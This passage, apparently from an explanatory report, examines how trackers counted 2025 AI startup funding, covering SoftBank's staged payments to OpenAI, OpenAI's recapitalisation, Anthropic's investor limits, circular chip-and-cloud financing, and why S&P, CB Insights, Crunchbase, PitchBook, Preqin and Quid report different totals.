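The payments followed that plan fairly closely, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Money paid |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | SoftBank and OpenAI sign for up to $40 billion | none |
| April | SoftBank makes its first payment | $7.5 billion |
| December 26 | SoftBank makes its second payment | $22.5 billion |
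| By December 26 | Co-investors pay their share | $11.0 billion |
| | Total | $41.0 billion |

The total came to $41 billion because other investors wanted more than the $10 billion SoftBank had set aside for them. SoftBank doesn't say when those investors paid. If the first closing went as planned, they put in $2.5 billion in April and the remaining $8.5 billion before the end of December.

S&P counted $40 billion in the first quarter, when OpenAI had probably received none of it. S&P's quarterly totals therefore show when companies signed deals rather than when they received the money. Moving just SoftBank's two payments to the quarters in which it made them would cut the application layer's first-quarter total from about $44 billion to $14 billion. The second quarter would rise from about $11 billion to $18 billion, and the fourth from about $21 billion to $44 billion. The $14 billion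 is still too high for the first quarter because it includes the co-investors' money.

The December payment may also be why Winslow's article places OpenAI's round in the fourth quarter, even though S&P's own data doesn't.

Counting this funding by signing date or by payment date makes little difference to the 2025 total, because the last payment arrived five days before the year ended. If it had arrived a week later, $22.5 billion would have fallen in 2026 under a count based on payment dates, but S&P's 2025 total would have stayed the same.

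### How SoftBank found the money

SoftBank signed before it had the $30 billion in cash. It expected to borrow its share of the April payment from Mizuho and other banks. To fund the rest, it sold assets and borrowed more over much of the year, as Smith (2025) described in *Softbank dumps its entire Nvidia portfolio worth $5.8 billion*. It sold $9.17 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile between June and September, then its whole stake in Nvidia in October. It also issued bonds, took out $8.5 billion in short-term loans for the OpenAI investment, and raised the limit on a loan against its shares in the chip designer Arm from $13.5 billion to $20 billion.

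SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the Nvidia sale was needed because the company had to invest more than $30 billion in OpenAI that year, and for that "we do need to divest our existing assets". David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, estimated that SoftBank had promised about $113 billion in investments but could fund only $58.5 billion. So there was a real chance, at least in November, that SoftBank would struggle to honour a commitment S&P had counted in full since the spring.

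SoftBank also had a good reason to sell other assets to raise the cash. The March agreement had fixed the price as well as the amount. SoftBank would have overpaid if OpenAI's valuation had then fallen, but it rose. In October, OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. SoftBank's $22.5 billion payment in December was still based on the March valuation of $300 billion, so the stake it bought was worth roughly $37 billion at October's price, ignoring any shares issued in between.

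### Anthropic's "up to $15 billion"

In November, Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The announcement gives no payment dates, and Nvidia and Microsoft could invest less than those maximums.

S&P counted the deal as a $15 billion round in the fourth quarter. CB Insights seems to have counted it in full as well, because its 2025 figure for Anthropic, $32.5 billion, equals the three rounds in the table plus $1 billion that Google invested in January.

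At least some of the money came later. Anthropic (2026) said its $30 billion round in February 2026 included "a portion" of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced, but didn't say how large the portion was. A tracker that counts both the round and the earlier investments in full would count that portion twice. If it was $5 billion, for example, the announced amounts would add up to $45 billion, but Anthropic would have received at most $40 billion.

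Anthropic's later accounts suggest that most of the $15 billion arrived after 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, which reports $141.1 billion raised to date and $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026. The difference leaves about $30 billion for the company's entire history through the end of 2025, which is less than CB Insights counted for 2025 alone.

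Of that $30 billion, Google's investment and the March and September rounds account for $17.5 billion, which leaves just under $13 billion. Amazon had raised its total investment to $8 billion in late 2024. If it had paid all of that by the end of 2025, less than $5 billion is left for Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic's early backers. In that case, at least $10 billion of the $15 billion had not yet arrived when S&P published its total for the year.

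This estimate is rough because the two figures in the prospectus may not cover the same kinds of financing, and Amazon may have paid more slowly than assumed. If the estimate is right, GenAI application companies received about $86 billion in 2025 instead of $95 billion, counting the extra $1 billion that went to OpenAI. Comparing that total with S&P's unadjusted 2024 figure would be unfair, because the 2024 figure presumably also includes money that investors promised that year but paid later.

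Investors can take years to pay what they have committed. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has committed $13 billion in total. It had paid $11.7 billion of that by the end of 2025, according to a summary of Microsoft's quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2026). The larger rounds of 2026 also included commitments. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion "in committed capital", and Anthropic's May round included $15 billion that cloud companies had previously committed, according to the Singaporean investor GIC.

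### xAI's mix of debt and shares

At the start of July 2025, xAI secured $10 billion through a combination of debt and equity, and Struta reported that it had to pay a steep interest rate on the debt. Borrowed money can buy chips too, but xAI has to pay it back, and a lender who charges a high rate is counting on repayment rather than on the company becoming much more valuable. A funding total that adds loans to share sales therefore overstates how much investors staked on a company's growth.

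S&P doesn't seem to have counted all of xAI's $10 billion in its generative AI funding data. By S&P's count, foundation model developers raised $64.83 billion in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI's round, Anthropic's March and September rounds and Mistral's round total about $58.5 billion, leaving about $6.3 billion for all other developers, including xAI. If S&P also counted the $2 billion rounds of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines in this category, xAI's share can't have been much more than $2 billion. S&P may have excluded the debt portion of xAI's deal or missed part of the deal.

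CB Insights counted $12.8 billion for xAI in 2025. The gap between that and S&P's xAI figure probably explains much of the difference between the two firms' figures for the big labs. With only a few billion dollars for xAI, S&P's total has enough room for the application makers' funding.

S&P's monthly series, by contrast, counted xAI's next round, in January 2026, at the full $20 billion, or 44% of that month's funding worldwide. CB Insights gives the same total but says only $7.5 billion of it was equity, so an equity-only count of the round would be a little over a third as large.

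### Why frontier labs need so much money

Most of the money is spent on computing. Anthropic's accounts show this most clearly, because the company had to disclose them before listing its shares. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), an article about a draft of the prospectus. Computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion, or 58% of those expenses and three times as much as in 2024. The operating loss was $8.06 billion.

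Labs need investors' money partly because they pay to train a model before it earns anything, and by the time customers are paying for it, they are already training the next one. Serving customers also costs more as they use the model more. Parekh found that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. On revenue of $376 million, its computing bill was over $900 million, and investors had to cover the difference.

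Labs that want their own data centres need even more money at the start, because they have to buy the chips and put up the buildings first, while companies that rent computing can pay month by month. Struta said in July 2025 that building makes labs less dependent on Microsoft and Amazon, which sell rival AI products, and makes new models easier to develop and run. xAI was one of the first to build a data centre on this scale, and Mistral announced plans for its own with support from the French government.

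Stargate is OpenAI's project with SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure. TheWrap, citing CNBC, reported that $18 billion of OpenAI's $40 billion round would go towards its share of the project. That is more than the $12.7 billion in revenue OpenAI expected for 2025.

Researchers are the other big expense, though their cost is harder to estimate. Anthropic spent about $5.3 billion in 2025 on everything except computing, including salaries, marketing and offices. This was more than its revenue, so it would have made an operating loss that year even if its computing had been free.

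Competition for leading researchers had become fierce by the middle of the year. Meta was trying to hire them away from OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence after delays to its own model. S&P described Meta's $14.8 billion purchase of a stake in Scale AI as a deal specifically to bring in talent, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to lead Meta's AI work. Meta also got a large stake in a working business, so the price wasn't only a hiring cost. Still, it was more than Anthropic spent on all its operations in 2025. A lab with no advertising business has to raise money from investors to compete with offers like that.

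Past losses explain only part of the labs' fundraising. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover another two and a half years of losses at that year's rate. It raised another $30 billion within six weeks. Its largest computing contracts run for seven to ten years and require it to pay for capacity long before it knows how many customers will use it. Parekh calculated that Anthropic's computing commitments totaled about $800 billion by October 2026.

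## What terms came with the largest investments?

SoftBank would provide half of OpenAI's $40 billion only if OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm, a condition that helped change who owned OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investment in Anthropic together with Anthropic's promise to buy computing from Microsoft worth at least twice that investment. Deals like this raised doubts about how much of the AI industry's revenue came from its own investments.

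### SoftBank's condition

Under the March 2025 agreement, SoftBank and its co-investors would pay OpenAI up to $30 billion in December if OpenAI completed a "recapitalization" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. Otherwise, they would pay $10 billion.

If OpenAI had missed the deadline and S&P had then cut the round to $20 billion, the 2025 total would have been about $75 billion, or twice the revised 2024 total, instead of $95 billion.

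According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because the company's old structure didn't offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to that structure.

SoftBank initially received "convertible interest rights", which would turn into preferred shares after the reorganisation. These shares came with a liquidation preference, the right to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. For example, $30 billion bought about 10% of OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation. If OpenAI were later sold for $100 billion, 10% of the price would be only $10 billion, but the preference would let the investor take back its $30 billion first, as long as the price was enough to repay everyone with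 the same right.

### What OpenAI reorganised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that expected to fund itself with donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

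An investor who put in $1 billion with a tenfold cap would receive at most $10 billion, however valuable OpenAI became, whereas ordinary shares have no such limit.

OpenAI's first plan for replacing this structure, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

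OpenAI completed the reorganisation on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

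OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

The caps disappeared, and the nonprofit lost its claim to everything above them. That claim would have been worth most if OpenAI became extremely valuable. To partly replace it, the Foundation received a warrant, which lets it acquire more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price would have to grow by nearly 17% a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would then be worth about $5 trillion.

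### What the attorneys general required

The two states had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances.

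The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for the attorney general's approval. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer.

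California signed a separate agreement with OpenAI that ties the nonprofit's control to special shares called Class N. As long as the nonprofit holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell a material part of the business or issue more Class N shares. According to the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its mission and give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. The notice requirement gives the state time to object but doesn't give it a veto.

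California Attorney General Rob Bonta said these concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

### Does the nonprofit really control OpenAI?

Critics mainly objected that the same people would run both organisations. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

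Bell belonged to a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits that wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. They had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the nonprofit's formal powers mattered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him as calling its control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. Both sides can cite this episode, because the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't keep him out.

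OpenAI answered that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and the business aligned. It also argued that the nonprofit would have little influence over AI if better-funded rivals overtook its company. That is a reasonable argument for raising money from investors, but a weaker one for giving the nonprofit and the company almost the same board, since a nonprofit with separate directors could also own shares in a well-funded company.

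The overlap between the two boards has shrunk only slightly. The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that role in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, counts two such directors out of 11 and calls this the bare minimum.

Some critics also thought the nonprofit had sold its rights too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites an argument by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI pointed to the warrant, but its public description doesn't give the number of shares, so outsiders can't work out how much of the difference the warrant makes up.

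Taylor (2025) said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. By December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Bracy (2026) later objected to the Class N shares in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointing out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. The arrangement protects the Foundation's control when OpenAI issues new shares and dilutes existing stakes. But it also means that a nonprofit with no money left in OpenAI could still choose the company's directors, whom the other shareholders would have to accept.

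No court has settled whether OpenAI's conversion was proper. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival lab xAI, accused Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the verdict did not address the central questions.

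The reorganisation removed the main uncertainty about SoftBank's investment. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) shows that when the company agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, the deal was subject only to "customary closing conditions".

### Anthropic's limits on its investors

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation and had no nonprofit to reorganise. It limited its largest investors' control mainly by selling them non-voting shares.

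Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026, and its contract capped the stake at 15%, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon held non-voting shares and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic expects Amazon to own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after its stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Together they would own about 28%, slightly more than Microsoft's stake in OpenAI after the 2025 reorganisation, but would generally have no votes.

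The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its single special share pays nothing. In October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares, describes the trust's job as helping to balance profit with Anthropic's public purpose.

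The trust avoids one of the conflicts at OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also run the company in which it holds its wealth. But the trust shares power over Anthropic with the seven co-founders. Just before the listing, they will receive a share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

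Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust's members made it look more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Critics could therefore make much the same complaint about Anthropic as about OpenAI, that the people running the business can outlast those meant to supervise them.

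Anthropic's investors also include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. No investor could take control by buying shares after the listing, because the publicly traded shares together will carry at most 49.9% of the vote.

### How circular financing works

The largest investors in AI labs include companies that sell them chips and cloud computing, which makes circular financing possible.

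Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products.

| Step | Chip maker's cash | Chip maker's revenue | Its shares in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| It invests in the lab | −$10 billion | none | $10 billion |
| The lab buys chips | +$8 billion | $8 billion | no change |
| Result | −$2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |

The $10 billion doesn't reduce the chip maker's profit because its accountants record the shares as an asset, not an expense. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports a $5 billion profit on the sale, but its cash has fallen by $5 billion.

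Nothing in this example is fraudulent, and whether the chip maker did well depends on what the shares are worth. If their true value is only $5 billion, the chip maker overpaid by $5 billion, which is equivalent to giving the lab a $5 billion discount on the chips. The sale then made no profit, although this won't show in the accounts until the chip maker writes down the shares.

If the lab's customers pay more than $8 billion for the AI services that run on those chips, outside demand supports the sale, and the investment only helped the lab buy chips sooner. If they pay very little, the lab can order more chips only by finding another investor.

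### The deal among Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia

In a November 2025 deal, Nvidia and Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. That computing would run on Nvidia's systems, so money from Nvidia could go to Anthropic, then to Microsoft for cloud services, and back to Nvidia for chips.

Anthropic also agreed to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional computing capacity, measured by the electricity the machines would use. Even without that, it promised to spend at least twice as much with Microsoft as the two companies promised to invest. The deal was circular, but if Anthropic spent all of their $15 billion on Azure, it would still need another $15 billion from customers or other investors.

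The $15 billion made up nearly 16% of S&P's $95 billion total for 2025, if S&P counted it in full. Suppliers' total share was somewhat higher, since Nvidia also led Reflection AI's $2 billion round and Microsoft joined OpenAI's $40 billion round. Most of the $95 billion still wasn't circular in the strict sense. SoftBank, the year's largest investor, is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centre project but doesn't sell OpenAI chips or cloud services.

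Amazon has a longer relationship of this kind with Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Amazon also gains when Anthropic's valuation rises, and Nolan reported that it recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its stake in the first quarter of 2026. A supplier that invests in a fast-growing lab can therefore report both higher sales and a paper profit on its shares.

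### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion?

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2025). OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, so the investment would be at most $10 billion per gigawatt. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia intended to build data centres and lease their capacity to OpenAI, while also investing the money to help pay for them.

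The two companies had signed only a letter of intent. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that they still hadn't completed a definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026).

Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, in a $110 billion round that also included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank, according to Gizmodo's *The $100 Billion OpenAI-Nvidia Deal Is Not Happening*. In March, Nvidia CEO Huang said that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) quoted him as saying that this might have been Nvidia's last chance to invest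 in such a company.

S&P can't have counted the September plan in its 2025 total, because the plan's $100 billion is more than that total. The record therefore doesn't depend on the plan, which was the most famous circular deal of the year.

Nvidia also supported OpenAI by agreeing in August 2026 to provide a financial guarantee for a data centre project in Ohio. A guarantor pays only if the party responsible for a debt or other obligation fails to pay. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reported that Nvidia had cut its initial guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee* (2026) gave the same upper limit.

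The smaller guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts at a site planned for 8 gigawatts. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. So although the $100 billion investment shrank to $30 billion, Nvidia could still lose more than $100 billion on OpenAI if the guarantee is near its limit and Nvidia has to pay it in full.

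### Why circular financing worries people

One worry is that a chip maker's investments in its own customers make demand look stronger than it is. The chip maker's rising sales encourage other investors to fund AI companies, which buy more chips. If the chip maker paid for some of those sales itself, they are weaker evidence of demand than the other investors think. S&P Global raised the same concern about complex financing in February 2026.

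Outsiders also struggle to see how much of a company's business depends on these ties. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and data centre hosts. Only four of 18 relationships between Anthropic and these companies were named in both sides' filings. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

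The other worry is that a failure at one lab would hurt many companies at once. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing, including some amounts that are only upper limits. OpenAI was the buyer for $730.4 billion of that total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Oracle was the seller for about $300 billion, all of it to OpenAI.

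If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would lose all of its business in that count. Microsoft would lose a customer that had promised to buy $250 billion of its services. Unlike a supplier that hadn't invested, Microsoft would also lose value on its OpenAI shares.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Google can make $30 billion of its latest investment depend on Anthropic's revenue. If sales were disappointing, Anthropic could lose some of that investment as well as revenue, just when its computing bills were rising.

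People who worry about circular financing often point to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment, an arrangement called vendor financing. Sales grew quickly until the boom ended and many of the borrowers went bankrupt. The equipment makers then lost both the loans and the customers, and the new networks turned out to have far more capacity than anyone needed.

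### Are AI's customers real?

Defenders of the AI deals say that, unlike many of those telecoms networks, the labs' products already have many users. Anthropic's accounts support their case. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, those costs were 55% of revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion, enough to cover the roughly $9 billion in computing and infrastructure costs and leave about $7 billion for other expenses.

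Anthropic's figures therefore fit the circular story much better in early 2025 than in 2026, but they don't prove that all of the demand came from paying end users. Some of Anthropic's customers were startups that also depended on investors, such as Cursor, which had negative gross margins. Venture capital invested in Cursor could become Anthropic's revenue, and then a cloud company's, without Cursor's users paying the full cost. Whether the labs' revenue can cover their much larger future commitments is a separate question.

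Defenders also point out that today's suppliers are in better financial shape. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn large profits from other customers and could survive losing everything they had invested in one lab. This is a good answer for those four companies, but it doesn't cover SoftBank, which planned to fund its February 2026 investment in OpenAI initially with bridge loans, short-term loans that a borrower expects to replace with other money.

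Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest in Anthropic rather than lend to it. A lab that sells shares to its supplier owes nothing on them if business goes badly, so the investment can't push it into bankruptcy. Lucent's customers had to repay their loans, so on this point the 2025 deals look safer than the telecoms ones.

The comparison with the 1990s, when Lucent lent customers the money to buy its products, fits some of the 2026 deals better. In March the chip designer Broadcom agreed to rent chips to Anthropic and accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to about $1.09 billion in a year. Under the contract, the borrowed money can only cover the rent, and Anthropic can't receive any of it in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest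 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

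## Why do other trackers give different totals for 2025?

Published totals for 2025 range from $35 billion for generative AI companies to $345 billion for AI companies of all kinds. Most of the difference comes from which companies each tracker counts. For foundation model developers alone, three trackers report similar totals of roughly $80 billion to $93 billion.

Crunchbase, CB Insights and PitchBook sell data on startups and publish some totals for free. Crunchbase's total comes from *AI Investment Doubles to $211B* (2026), a press release from the conference organiser HumanX. CB Insights' total comes from Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics*. PitchBook's US figures come from PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report it produces with the National Venture Capital Association. Its worldwide AI figure is calculated from GamesBeat's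 *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, which puts AI at 52.7% of the $512 billion in global VC deals.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its data from the firm Quid, while the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from another firm, Preqin.

| Data from | What the total covers | 2025 total | 2025 divided by 2024 | Published |
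|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | GenAI applications | over $95 billion | about 2.6 | January 2026 |
| S&P | GenAI applications and infrastructure | about $130 billion | about 1.9 | January 2026 |
| S&P | All AI | over $200 billion | — | February 2026 |
| Crunchbase | All AI | $211 billion | about 1.9 | January 2026 |
| CB Insights | All AI | $225.8 billion | nearly 2 | January 2026 |
| PitchBook | All AI, US only | $222.1 billion | about 2.0 | January 2026 |
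| PitchBook | All AI | about $270 billion | — | January 2026 |
| Preqin | GenAI | $35.3 billion | — | February 2026 |
| Preqin | All AI | $258.7 billion | — | February 2026 |
| Quid | GenAI | $170.9 billion | over 3 | April 2026 |
| Quid | All AI | $344.7 billion | about 2.3 | April 2026 |

Stanford HAI also gives a total of $581.7 billion, which covers much more than startup funding. It includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, as well as minority stakes and stock-market listings.

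### Foundation model developers

Crunchbase found that foundation labs raised $87 billion in 2025, up 180%. CB Insights' 41% share for developers of large language models works out to about $93 billion. Both figures are close to the earlier estimate of $80 billion to $84 billion from S&P's data, and Crunchbase's growth rate supports the estimate that these companies' funding rose to 2.7 to 2.8 times its 2024 level. The three firms' figures aren't fully independent, since all three learn about the largest rounds from many of the same announcements.

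Crunchbase classified another 19% of its total, about $40 billion, as infrastructure funding, compared with S&P's $35 billion. That leaves about $84 billion for everything else in Crunchbase's total. S&P's only other GenAI category, application makers, raised $11 billion to $15 billion. So most of the $81 billion gap between Crunchbase's total and S&P's $130 billion comes from companies that are neither foundation model developers nor infrastructure suppliers.

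### Which companies count as AI

Many of those companies use AI that isn't generative, or use AI as part of another product. Crunchbase's total includes robotics and "deep tech" (11%) and AI software for health and security (15%). CB Insights includes the defence companies Helsing and Anduril, humanoid robot makers such as Figure, and developers of self-driving technology.

Project Prometheus, a startup co-founded by Jeff Bezos, shows how much one such choice can matter. PitchBook and CB Insights both listed its $6.2 billion round in November 2025 among the quarter's largest. S&P can't have counted it as a GenAI application, because that category raised only about $21.4 billion that quarter, and Anthropic's and Anysphere's rounds would have left about $4 billion for every other company.

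S&P has also used more than one definition of AI. In October, Struta put funding for the whole AI industry at $110.17 billion for the first nine months of 2025. In February, S&P Global reported $200 billion for the full year. AI companies would have had to raise about $90 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that total, but S&P's monthly articles counted only about $95 billion for all industries in those three months. The February figure must therefore cover many more companies.

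Totals differ even more because trackers count different companies as "generative AI". The OECD's total for generative AI is $35.3 billion, which is less than OpenAI alone raised. Preqin puts Anthropic, Mistral and xAI under "IT infrastructure and hosting", an industry that raised $109.3 billion. The OECD's generative AI figure probably leaves out most of the big labs' money for a similar reason.

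Quid identifies generative AI companies by keywords and industry tags, and Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) warns that this method can misclassify some companies. Quid's growth of more than 200% in 2025 implies that its 2024 total was below $57 billion, less than S&P's $67.5 billion for applications and infrastructure. In 2025, Quid's total was $41 billion higher than S&P's. Because the gap changes, nobody can convert one series into the other. Our World in Data's chart also adjusts Quid's figures to 2021 prices, which lowers the 2025 total.

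The OECD identifies AI companies by combining Preqin's categories with an automated keyword search of company descriptions. It found that these companies took 61% of the world's venture capital. CB Insights puts the share at 48%, and Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at just over a quarter. By Crunchbase's figures, foundation labs alone took about a fifth, so Bain's definition can't include many other companies.

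### Debt and corporate investors

CB Insights counts only equity. PitchBook leaves out loans but includes rounds that combine debt with equity. A $20 billion round with $7.5 billion of equity, like xAI's in January 2026, would add $7.5 billion to CB Insights' total and could add all $20 billion to PitchBook's.

CB Insights may have counted that $7.5 billion in 2025. Its *State of Venture* (2026) lists a $7.5 billion round for xAI in October, the same amount as the equity in the January round. If it is the same money, it makes up more than half of the $12.8 billion that CB Insights recorded for xAI in 2025. That would explain much of the gap between CB Insights and S&P, which counted the round in January.

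Leaving out corporate investors would make a bigger difference than leaving out debt. In PitchBook's data, US deals with at least one corporate investor totaled $196.7 billion in 2025, or 58% of all US venture funding. That sum includes what other investors put into the same deals, so the corporations' own share was smaller.

### One OpenAI round in two different quarters

PitchBook-NVCA (2025) counted OpenAI's $40 billion round in the first quarter, as S&P did. CB Insights split the round and dated SoftBank's $22.5 billion instalment to October 26, although the deal was signed in March and the instalment was paid in December.

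CB Insights still counted $41 billion for OpenAI over the whole year. But its fourth-quarter total for all US startups was $114.9 billion, compared with PitchBook's $91.6 billion, and the $23.3 billion difference is almost exactly the size of SoftBank's instalment. Fourth-quarter funding was slightly lower than first-quarter funding in PitchBook's data, but more than 50% higher in CB Insights' worldwide data.

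CB Insights seems to have moved the instalment to a later quarter during the year. freewritings.law's *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025) puts CB Insights' AI total for the first half at $116.1 billion, and Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024’s Record Total of $108B* reports more than $45 billion for the third quarter, which makes at least $161 billion in nine months. CB Insights' final figures are $225.8 billion for the year and $83.2 billion for the fourth quarter, which leaves only $142.6 billion for the same nine months. Moving $22.5 billion from March to October would explain the drop if late reports of other deals added a few billion back.

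Preqin must also have treated at least one of the year's biggest deals differently. The OECD puts the five largest AI deals of 2025 at almost $63 billion combined, but OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion and $15 billion rounds alone would total $68 billion.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta's $14.8 billion purchase of a minority stake in Scale AI is hard to classify because Meta isn't a venture capital firm and it hired Scale's founder as part of the deal. CB Insights calls it a "quasi-acquisition", according to Crowdfund Insider.

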